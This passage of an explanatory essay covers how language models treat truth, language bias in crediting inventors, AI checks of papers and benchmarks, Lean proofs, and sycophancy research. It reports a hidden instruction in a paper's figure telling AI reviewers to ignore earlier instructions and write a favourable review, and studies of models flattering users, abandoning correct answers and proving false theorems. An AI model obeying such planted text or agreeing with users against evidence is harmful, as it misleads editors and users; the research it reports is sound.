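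All these results come from one researcher, and from models far smaller than those in public use. The largest, with 3.08 billion parameters, had processed less than half of its training text. The design of the model may also matter. At about 415 million parameters, a newer design gave the truth 56.8 per cent against random errors, while an older one gave it 51.2 per cent, close to what copying frequencies would produce. The paper makes no claims about commercial models.

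### Clues about the source

Ordinary text also differs from these exercises because its errors tend to come in groups. A page that gets one medical fact wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed how a model could use this pattern. They trained a very simple model on text that grouped true statements with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. The model learned to separate true from false internally, because identifying which kind of text it was processing improved its predictions.

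This gives a model more information than the frequency of a claim. But such grouping would presumably also separate two rival schools of thought, without labeling either as correct.

A model may also have learned that some kinds of source are more reliable. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models contradictory claims in the prompt, each with an invented source. The models preferred claims attributed to governments and newspapers over those attributed to individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

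### Who invented the radio?

The language of a question is another clue for a model. Many Russians learn that Alexander Popov invented the radio, and many Italians learn that Guglielmo Marconi did. A model trained on both countries' texts can predict them better by learning which name usually appears in each language, much as Krestnikov's models learned which error follows a last digit.

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of a question changes whom models credit with an invention or discovery. They asked 11 models about 21 inventions and discoveries in 12 languages, using questions such as "Who invented the radio?" or "Was the radio invented by Marconi or by Popov?", and repeated each question five times. They collected 75,896 usable answers in June 2026. They assigned each claimant the main language of the country that makes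 the claim, so Popov's language was Russian, and compared how often the models named the claimant in that language with how often they did in the other eleven.

| Claimant | Invention | Named in own language | Named in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | 98% | 79% |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | 81% | 66% |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | 65% | 51% |
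| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | 89% | 83% |
| Guglielmo Marconi | Radio | 100% | 98% |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | 100% | 100% |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | 68% | 69% |

The models named the most famous claimants in nearly every answer, so language could hardly affect how often those claimants appeared. Language mattered most for people who are less well known internationally, but not for all of them. For example, the models named Paulescu no more often in Romanian than in other languages.

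Popov's difference of 37 percentage points was the largest, and the average increase over all claimants was 6.3 points. Overall, asking in the claimant's own language multiplied the odds that the models would name that person by 1.80 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). This would raise a 50 per cent chance of being named to 64 per cent, but a 90 per cent chance only to 94 per cent.

The models rarely presented the person they named as the undisputed inventor, doing so in only 4.6 per cent of answers. In 60.5 per cent they presented the question as genuinely disputed, and in another 34.9 per cent they gave a main inventor but mentioned a rival or said that credit was disputed. Answers that gave a single name as settled fact were much more common for insulin (23.6 per cent), where Frederick Banting is the famous claimant, than for radio (0.8 per cent). They fell from 11.2 per cent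 when the question was open to 3.1 per cent when it named two candidates.

### The control case

Guey and colleagues included magnetic resonance imaging as a control. Its three main claimants, Raymond Damadian, Paul Lauterbur and Peter Mansfield, are all assigned English, so no national tradition in another language should favour one of them over the others. The researchers report little or no effect of language in this case.

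In the control, the models still named Damadian and Mansfield 4 points more often in English than in other languages, and Lauterbur 2 points more often. For Mansfield, the confidence interval ran from 2 to 5 points. Models may mention slightly more people on this topic when asked in English, regardless of any dispute between countries. Popov's 37-point difference is far too large for this to explain, but Meucci's 6-point difference is not much larger than those in the control.

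Two language models, rather than people, recorded which names appeared in the answers. They agreed on 98.4 per cent of the decisions but could make the same mistakes, such as missing a Russian name spelled in another alphabet. Such mistakes can't fully explain the effect, because it also appeared for claimants whose languages use the Latin alphabet, for whom the odds rose by a factor of 1.49.

It is less clear why language has this effect. Guey and colleagues used the length of each person's Wikipedia article in each language to check whether the effect came from how much had been written about them. Allowing for this barely reduced the effect. They also counted eight kinds of official recognition, including holidays, stamps and statues. Recognition strengthened the effect, but Choe Yun-ui, a Korean claimant for printing with none of the eight, still gained 11 points in Korean. The models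 replied in the question's language 99.2 per cent of the time, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reading a question in Russian from that of writing an answer in Russian.

The language of the prompt may matter less in other tasks. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used models to score the histories of different countries, then repeated the scoring for five of those countries with translated prompts. The models often still reasoned in English. The study concludes that the scores depended more on the historical record the models had learned than on the language of the prompt, though it did not test language fully. A model that reasons in English before it replies may draw on much the same sources whichever language the user chose.

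### National traditions and false rules

National traditions about inventors resemble coherent errors in some respects. A schoolbook, a museum and an annual holiday that all honour the same person support each other, just as answers derived from one false rule do. Guey and colleagues give a classic example of a state creating credit for an invention in this way: the Soviet campaign that established Popov as the inventor of radio.

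Yet a claim can be officially promoted and still be reasonable. Guey and colleagues deny that these disputes are "trivia with hidden correct answers". They cite the sociologist Robert Merton, who observed that several people often make the same discovery independently. They also cite the statistician Stephen Stigler, whose "law" holds that discoveries are routinely named after someone other than the first discoverer. Deciding whom to credit therefore requires deciding what counts as inventing, which might be having the idea, building the first working device, getting the patent or making the version that other people adopted.

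Someone who credits Johannes Gutenberg with inventing printing can accept that Bi Sheng worked about four centuries earlier. If we apply Chalmers's test and drop the word "invented", the two sides may agree about who made what and when, and differ only about whether the first maker or the one whose method spread across Europe deserves the credit. A model that names Bi Sheng more often in Chinese is following local usage and has made no factual mistake, but readers in one language may never learn that the other usage exists.

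It would be a mistake for a model to give different dates in different languages. Guey and colleagues recorded whom the models named but not whether the details in the answers were correct, so their results do not show how often this happens. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran, 2025) came closer to testing it. The study gave 13 models 14 statements about Romanian history in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English, and required a yes or no answer.

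The answers hardly varied with language where historians broadly agree, such as on the responsibility of Ion Antonescu's regime for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. They varied much more on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. On a scale where 1 means full agreement with the majority of all models and languages, the Hungarian answers scored 0.38. The meaning of "predominantly" is somewhat open to argument, but the question is mainly about population figures. If a model answers yes in Romanian and no in Hungarian, either at least one answer is wrong or the two answers rely on different meanings of the word.

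Other statements in the same list involve values or definitions as well as facts. Whether the Treaty of Trianon, which took Transylvania from Hungary in 1920, was an injustice to Hungarians depends largely on values, and whether Romanian and Moldovan are different languages depends on what counts as a language. A plain yes or no doesn't show these differences, and the instruction forbade the models to answer "it depends".

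Some of the variation was random rather than a product of national traditions. When Cocu and colleagues asked a model the same question four times in one language, it gave the same answer every time in only 75 to 81 per cent of cases. A single yes in Romanian and a single no in Hungarian could therefore differ by chance. Someone who repeats the question in each language and still finds a difference between the languages has good reason to suspect that the sources really disagree. The answers alone will not show which side has the population figures right, though other evidence, such as a census, might.

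## AI checks of published papers, answer keys and proofs

Readers can check many claims in research papers by redoing a calculation, comparing a sentence with a table or finding a counterexample to a theorem. This makes papers a good test of whether an AI can find experts' mistakes.

### A checker for AI papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers about AI. The papers came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and a journal, TMLR. Other researchers had reviewed all of them before publication. The checker works in four steps:

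1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions. Its instructions exclude matters of opinion, such as whether the work is original.
2. A second run of GPT-5 rechecks each item and removes those that look like false alarms. It also marks as "substantive" any mistake that could change the results or mislead a typical reader.
3. A smaller model sorts the mistakes into categories. Just over half turned out to be in mathematics or formulas.
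4. GPT-5 proposes a correction if it can find a safe one.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 per cent of papers. The average number flagged per paper rose over time.

| Outlet | Flags per paper, earliest year | Flags per paper, 2025 | Papers with a "substantive" flag, all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 30.8% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 23.8% |
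| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–23) | 5.5 | 36.0% |

Longer papers have more room for mistakes, and NeurIPS had changed its rules on where appendices go, so Bianchi and colleagues repeated the NeurIPS count on only the first ten pages of each paper. The number of mistakes found still rose over time. Reading this as a real trend also assumes that the checker was equally reliable for papers from every year. If recent papers used more notation unfamiliar to GPT-5, false alarms would have increased too.

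### How people confirmed the mistakes

The researchers took 60 papers at random from those with at least one "substantive" flag, divided them among themselves and judged all 316 flags in them. They confirmed 263, which gives a precision (the share of flags that are real errors) of 83.2 per cent. The judges had built the checker and could read its reasons, so they may have been inclined to agree with it. Precision could also differ in papers without a substantive flag.

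Some of the mistakes leave little room for bias. In one paper, the text gave 500 steps for a procedure and a table gave 1,000. Another paper claimed that its method gave every network of points a different summary. The checker found a bad step in the proof, and a human reviewer then showed that the claim was false, using an example that anyone can check without trusting GPT-5 or the reviewer. The summary pools the points' values before and after a transformation, and the theorem allows a transformation that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. A network with the values 0 and 2 then has the same summary as a network with the values 1 and 3, because both produce the pool 0, 1, 2, 3.

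A third paper gave the size of a well-known dataset as 30 million pairs, when it has about 0.3 million. The checker could not search the web, so GPT-5 must have learned the right size in training. A model trained on human text is well suited to catching this kind of error, because other papers are unlikely to repeat it.

Many false alarms came from the software that converted the papers into text. In one case it lost a square root sign, so a correct formula with 1/√*n* reached GPT-5 as 1/*n*. The checker also marked one paper's use of *Z* for a list of probabilities as a mistake. The paper had defined the letter clearly, but other papers usually use different ones.

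The checker's ratings of which mistakes were important often differed from the human reviewers' ratings. The checker marked 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but both marked only 62 of the same ones. The checker was fairly good at correcting mistakes. It proposed corrections for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and the researchers accepted 157 of those corrections.

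The researchers also measured recall, the share of all the mistakes in a paper that the checker finds. Nobody has a complete list of the mistakes in an ordinary paper, so the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had helped to write. The checker found 60 per cent of them. If the same rates held for all 2,500 papers, about 3.9 of the 4.66 flags per paper would be real mistakes, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes in total. This estimate is rough, because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

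### Why false alarms can outnumber real errors

A checker can catch most errors and still be wrong about most of the claims it flags. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and that a checker flags 80 per cent of the wrong claims but also 10 per cent of the sound ones. It flags 40 wrong claims and 95 sound ones, so its precision, the share of flagged claims that are wrong, is 40 out of 135, or about 30 per cent.

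The odds calculation for the three doctors gives the same result. A flag is eight times as likely for a wrong claim as for a sound one (0.8/0.1), so it multiplies the odds of an error by 8. Those odds start at 50 to 950, so after a flag they are still only 40 to 95. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example.

| Change to the example | Real errors flagged | False alarms | Precision |
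|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| The checker catches every wrong claim | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| The checker flags only 1% of sound claims | 40 | 9.5 | 81% |
| A second, independent checker with the same rates has to agree | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| Half of the 1,000 claims are wrong | 400 | 50 | 89% |

Reducing false alarms improves precision much more than catching the remaining errors does. A second checker also helps a lot, but only if its mistakes are independent of the first checker's. Bianchi and colleagues used GPT-5 for both steps, so the second run may have repeated some of the first run's mistakes.

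The last row shows that precision depends on how common errors are. In a field with fewer errors, a larger share of the same checker's flags would be false alarms, so the 83.2 per cent figure applies only to papers like those in the test.

A claim is less likely to be wrong if the check does not flag it. In the original example, 10 of the 865 unflagged claims are wrong, or about 1.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all the claims checked.

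### "Clear errors" in almost every article

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors" in their research methods, and instructed them not to mention errors they were unsure about. For three of the journals, the table shows the share of articles that each model flagged as having clear errors, excluding answers that did not follow the required format.

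| Journal | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-OSS | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanities* | 58% | 58% | 97% |
| *Molecules* | 78% | 80% | 97% |
| *Sustainability* | 86% | 95% | over 99% |

The figures depended much more on which of the three models was used than on the journal, which suggests that the answers were not based mainly on what was in the articles. Thelwall checked some of the claims by hand. Some were wrong, and others correctly identified trivial errors, such as a missing decimal point. Only two of the 30 articles had a plausible serious error, and both were too complex to be sure about.

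Gemma 3 claimed clear errors in 4,967 of the 4,990 *Sustainability* articles for which it gave a usable answer. Flagging nearly every article would hardly help anyone find the seriously flawed ones, even if it caught them all. The models were smaller than GPT-5, and the question was harder to answer objectively. Researchers will agree on whether two numbers are equal, but they can reasonably disagree about whether a sample was large enough.

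Thelwall mainly tested whether the models could identify retracted articles. The test used 161 articles that had attracted a lot of attention and that journals had retracted well before the models' training ended. Given the title and abstract, the models identified only 12 to 18 per cent of them as retracted. They often answered that nothing in the text indicated a retraction. The training text probably included news of many of these retractions, but the models seldom connected it with the article they were given. A system that can search the web could look up the article's status.

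AI checks are easier to confirm when the question is narrow. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. They looked for references to papers that do not exist, using AI to separate these from real references with sloppy formatting. About one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had an invented reference, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Anyone who doubts a result can check it by searching for the cited paper.

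### Errors planted in papers

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors that were more serious than the ones Bianchi and colleagues planted. They had a language model, either Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5, list the main claims of each of a set of papers accepted by a 2025 machine learning conference. The model then altered the text so that one of the claims no longer held but the rest of the paper stayed coherent. Human annotators checked 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 of them valid scientific errors.

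The final test had 713 papers with one planted error each. Five models read the papers and could list up to ten suspicious passages, starting with the most serious. A model succeeded if any passage on its list matched the altered text.

| Model | Found the error in its first three passages | Found it in ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
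| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

A reader who checked all ten of GPT-5's suggestions for every paper would find the planted error in fewer than four papers in ten. These rates are low partly because Xi and colleagues removed the easy errors. They told the model that had planted each error that one of the paper's claims had been broken, and discarded the error if the model could find it. Only 39 per cent of the errors planted by Gemini and 7 per cent of those planted by GPT-5 remained after this and other filters. The results therefore measure how well 2025 models found errors chosen for their difficulty, and natural errors may be easier to find.

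An AI can also miss errors because nobody asks it to look for them. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, including abstracts that gave a different number from the results and sentences that reversed the direction of a trend. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. They detected 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2 per cent when also told to check numbers and figures against each other. In the ordinary reviews, neither model noticed any of the reversed trends.

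The reviews looked competent despite these failures. Both models gave average scores between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, even to papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4 on average. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the models had not received. Both models are older and weaker than current leading systems, so their detection rates are weak evidence of what those systems can do. But any reviewer, human or AI, can write a fluent assessment without comparing the abstract with the tables.

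Authors can also try to manipulate an AI reviewer. Retraction Watch describes a paper with an instruction hidden in one of its figures, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. The instruction was for any AI reading the paper to ignore its earlier instructions and write a review that was "balanced but ultimately good". The publisher retracted the paper.

### Faulty answer keys

Test writers make mistakes too. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch published a revision that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58 per cent on the old version. The real effect was probably smaller, because a problem can contain an error and still have the right official answer.

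OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model has to fix a bug in a program, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. In at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), the tests rejected correct solutions. Such a test might require a function name that the problem never mentions.

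OpenAI used the models' repeated failures to choose which problems to check, and at least 59.4 per cent of those problems were faulty. The failures alone could not confirm a fault, because the models might have found the problems too hard. To confirm a fault, someone has to show that a solution does what the problem asks and still fails the test.

The 82 faulty problems make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, so at least that share of it is faulty. The full share is probably well below 59.4 per cent, because problems that models usually solve are less likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. Before the audit, someone comparing two good models might have mistaken a difference in scores on these problems for a difference in skill. The better model could have lost marks for a correct repair that the test's author had not thought of.

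### How a proof checker works

Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof without relying on an answer key or a reviewer's judgement. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a form that a computer can check. A proof in Lean starts from axioms, which are basic assumptions, and from theorems that Lean has already checked. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if any step does not.

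In Lean, a writer who has not yet proved a step can put the word "sorry" in its place and continue. A finished proof must not contain "sorry" or any extra axioms. When OpenAI released proofs of ten open problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean code did not contain "sorry".

The proof checker Lean applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and its result does not depend on how many people believe the theorem. A language model, by contrast, is trained to predict what people write. An AI can make thousands of bad attempts at a proof, and Lean will reject them all until one works.

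Translating a written proof into a language such as Lean is called formalisation, and it can reveal mistakes that the author missed. In October 2023 the mathematician Terence Tao was formalising *A Maclaurin type inequality*, a paper that he had already posted online. One of its arguments used the expression

½ log [(*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1)].

When *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the denominator is zero, so the expression has no finite value. The problem affected only small values of *n*, and Tao repaired the argument by treating them separately. A human reader can easily miss a fault like this because the argument works in nearly every case, but Lean requires a proof that covers every case.

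### When the Lean proof differs from the paper

Lean checks only the text written in Lean. If a language model translates a paper into Lean, the translation may contain a different proof from the original. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The theorem is that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a proof that wrongly claimed *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, this formula gives −1 although *p*(0) is 1. They asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to turn this proof into Lean. It produced a proof that Lean accepted, because it had used the correct formula, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the proof they had asked it to translate was still wrong.

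They found similar differences in a much more important proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether their solutions always stay smooth. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a solution can break down in finite time, and released a paper and a Lean version.

Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds how fast the solution of a simpler equation can vary. In the paper, limits on the first *m* + 4 derivatives of the input are enough to limit the first *m* derivatives of the output. The Lean version requires limits on *m* + 5 derivatives of the input for the same conclusion, so it proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument.

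Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The Lean proof may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether solutions can break down, but a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in other work still has to check the paper's version.

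They also argue that no algorithm could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can do this for all programs. This result is about the hardest cases and does not show how often translations go wrong in practice.

### When the theorem is not the one people wanted

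A more serious problem arises when the formal theorem does not mean what people think it means. Lean can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement answers the original question.

Critics say this happened with another Millennium Prize problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. Solving it requires a proof that the theory exists in a precise sense and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved the existence part. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who later released the Lean code.

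*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official problem description excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. If the post is right, OpenAI claimed too much even if every step of the Lean proof is valid. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a later post on the same blog, adds that the committee mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the written claims. That check would not reveal a mismatch between those claims and the official problem.

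A short, familiar statement makes this kind of mistake less likely. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, takes only a few lines to state. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof obtained with the help of AI and published it in Lean. At the end of the month, Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reported that experts were still assessing the proof but that some members of the Lean community had "full confidence" in it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), another summary of the article, adds that researchers had already verified the proof.

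### The manuscripts OpenAI released in October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts covered 372 groups of related results. A day later OpenAI withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and that the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements.

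Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, says experts detected it. The argument failed either way, but who found the error matters for judging how well OpenAI can check its own work.

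By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results had a proof in Lean. A faulty step in these formal proofs is very unlikely. Experts still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript and decide whether the result is new and interesting. They also have to read the written proof if they want to rely on it, as the Navier–Stokes case shows.

The other 58 per cent or so had no formal proof of their main result, and OpenAI has warned that unformalised results may contain errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

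Expert reading has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant, and that only one had a formal verification in Lean. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the results.

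Some of the proofs are also very hard to follow. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Millennium Prize problem. The result would simplify the work of the number theorist Dongryul Kim, but 72news.ru reports that nobody had verified the proof yet. Kim said he did not know whether anyone understood it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

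Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4 per cent, but this counts only the errors someone found within a day. Experts could estimate the real error rate by checking a random sample of the unformalised proofs. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands.

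## An AI that tells a user or a clinician they are wrong

Unlike people who run a paper through an AI checker, most people who ask a chatbot a question aren't looking for criticism, so a model that detects a mistake in the question has to point it out without being asked.

Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which such a correction seems to have worked. Njeri, a clinician in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant, a possible sign of a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes. She sent the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect.

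To correct a person, an AI must detect the mistake and say so, and the person must change their mind for a good reason. Each of these steps can fail separately. A model that detects 80 per cent of mistakes, mentions 70 per cent of those it detects and convinces half of the people it tells will correct 28 per cent of mistakes. A person may also change their mind for a bad reason, such as the model's confident tone, in which case a false alarm in the same tone would have convinced them too.

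### Mistakes that a model notices but does not mention

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave models false statements, either in a question about whether the statement was true or in an ordinary request for information. Models that could identify a falsehood when asked did not always object to it in an ordinary request. The difference was smaller for the Qwen 3.5 models than for the others.

When the models did object, they often mixed the correction with agreement, so a user could easily miss it. For example, a user who asked which red wine is best for the heart might get a list of wines followed by a remark that the benefit is doubtful. The models also objected less to a false statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. A model that can already tell a statement is false has no good reason to trust it more because it came from a textbook, though trusting textbooks more is usually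 sensible.

### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. One likely cause is the stage of training in which human raters compare sample answers, as forty workers did for InstructGPT. Developers use these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher.

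*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Sharma and colleagues analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to score higher with the reward model sometimes made it less truthful.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose an agreeable wrong answer over a correct one 60 per cent of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Reward models usually turn these odds into a difference in score, equal to their logarithm. Developers then train the language model to raise its score, but subtract a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best available strategy multiplies the original odds of agreeing by

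1.5^(1/β).

For β = 0.1, this is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that originally agreed with a mistaken user 10 per cent of the time would then do so about 87 per cent of the time. Training may stop well short of this, but the calculation shows how a mild bias in the raters can become a strong one in the model.

The evidence that this happens in practice is less direct. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, notes that earlier studies were mostly observational and did not cleanly separate the possible causes. Researchers still disagree about the explanation, as the title of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) suggests. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that no amount of preference data can solve the problem because people's comparisons mix up agreement with quality. That seems too strong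 for questions with known answers, because developers can show raters the answer or reward the model directly for being right.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its widely used GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering to be reliable.

### Proofs of false theorems

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested whether models would object when a user asked them to prove something false. They began with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini used the official solutions to write false but plausible versions, which an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist then revised or discarded. One original problem asked for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon with six given corners. The altered version asked for a proof of the false claim that the difference is 40.

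The final test had 504 false statements. A response counted as sycophantic if it tried to prove the false statement without noticing the flaw. GPT-5-mini also judged the responses, with the majority of three votes deciding, and agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of a sample of 250. Petrov and colleagues checked whether each model could solve the original problems, and the last two columns of the table divide the problems that require a full proof by that result.

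| Model | Sycophantic, all problems | Proof problems it could solve | Proof problems it could not solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 40.0% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 46.6% | 37.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.6% | 43.8% | 67.0% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 56.3% | 47.1% | 64.8% |
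| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

Most models accepted false statements much more often when they could not solve the original problem, so many of these failures probably happened because the model did not notice the mistake. But when GPT-5 could prove the original theorem, it still tried to prove the false version about a fifth of the time.

In another experiment, Petrov and colleagues edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself, and the rates rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. Deference to the user may therefore not be the main reason models accept false theorems. They may tend to treat any problem they are given as sound.

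Telling the models to check the statement first helped, especially with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34.1 points. Most of the improvement came from responses that detected the mistake and proved the correct theorem without pointing out the error, so the user might never learn of it. Training Qwen3-4B on examples of good responses reduced its rate only from 55.6 to 51.0 per cent. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Asking for the proof in Lean would give a user some protection.

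### Objections to a correct answer

Other tests begin with a correct answer and have the user object to it. *FIGS* (2026) describes the design of one of these, SycEval, which Fanous and colleagues built in 2025 from mathematical and medical questions. The model answers a question, then receives an objection at one of four levels:

1. The user says the answer is wrong.
2. The user also claims to be an expert.
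3. The user also gives a justification.
4. The user also cites a source that does not exist.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports how often models give up correct answers after an objection that contains no argument. The study used multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly, including when the options were reordered. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave up 38.6 per cent of its correct answers, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 gave up 10.7 per cent and Gemma-2-9B-it gave up 0.8 per cent. All three are small open-weight models, so these rates are weak evidence about current leading systems, but the wide range suggests that giving way is not inevitable.

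Small details of a test can also change its result. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that only some of SycEval's simple objections suggest a different answer, and that whether they do varies with the timing of the objection. Comparing early and late objections therefore mixes the effect of timing with the effect of suggesting an answer.

Changing an answer after an objection can be reasonable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure of the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. The AI goes wrong when it gives an unsupported claim more weight than it deserves.

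The odds calculation used for the three doctors can also show how much an objection should lower a model's confidence. Suppose that users object to half of a model's wrong answers and to a tenth of its right ones. An objection should then cut the odds that the answer is right to a fifth of what they were. If the model was 95 per cent confident, with odds of 19 to 1, its confidence should fall to 79 per cent and it should keep its answer. If it was 70 per cent confident, its confidence should fall to 32 per cent and it should look for a better answer.

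Whether objections do harm overall also depends on how often the model was right at first. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the user objects to every answer. If the model abandons a tenth of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, it loses 9 correct answers and gains 5. Its score falls even though it changes its answer more often when the objection is justified.

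*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when replies were too short for models to finish their reasoning, caving in and self-correction behaved like two results of a single tendency to change the answer, and suppressing one suppressed the other. When models had enough room to reason, the two became separate effects, and self-correction became the larger one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) challenged models on 1,000 questions they had answered correctly, but told them to reply with only a concise answer and no explanation. Tests like this may make models look more sycophantic than they would be in ordinary use.

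### Rejecting a true correction

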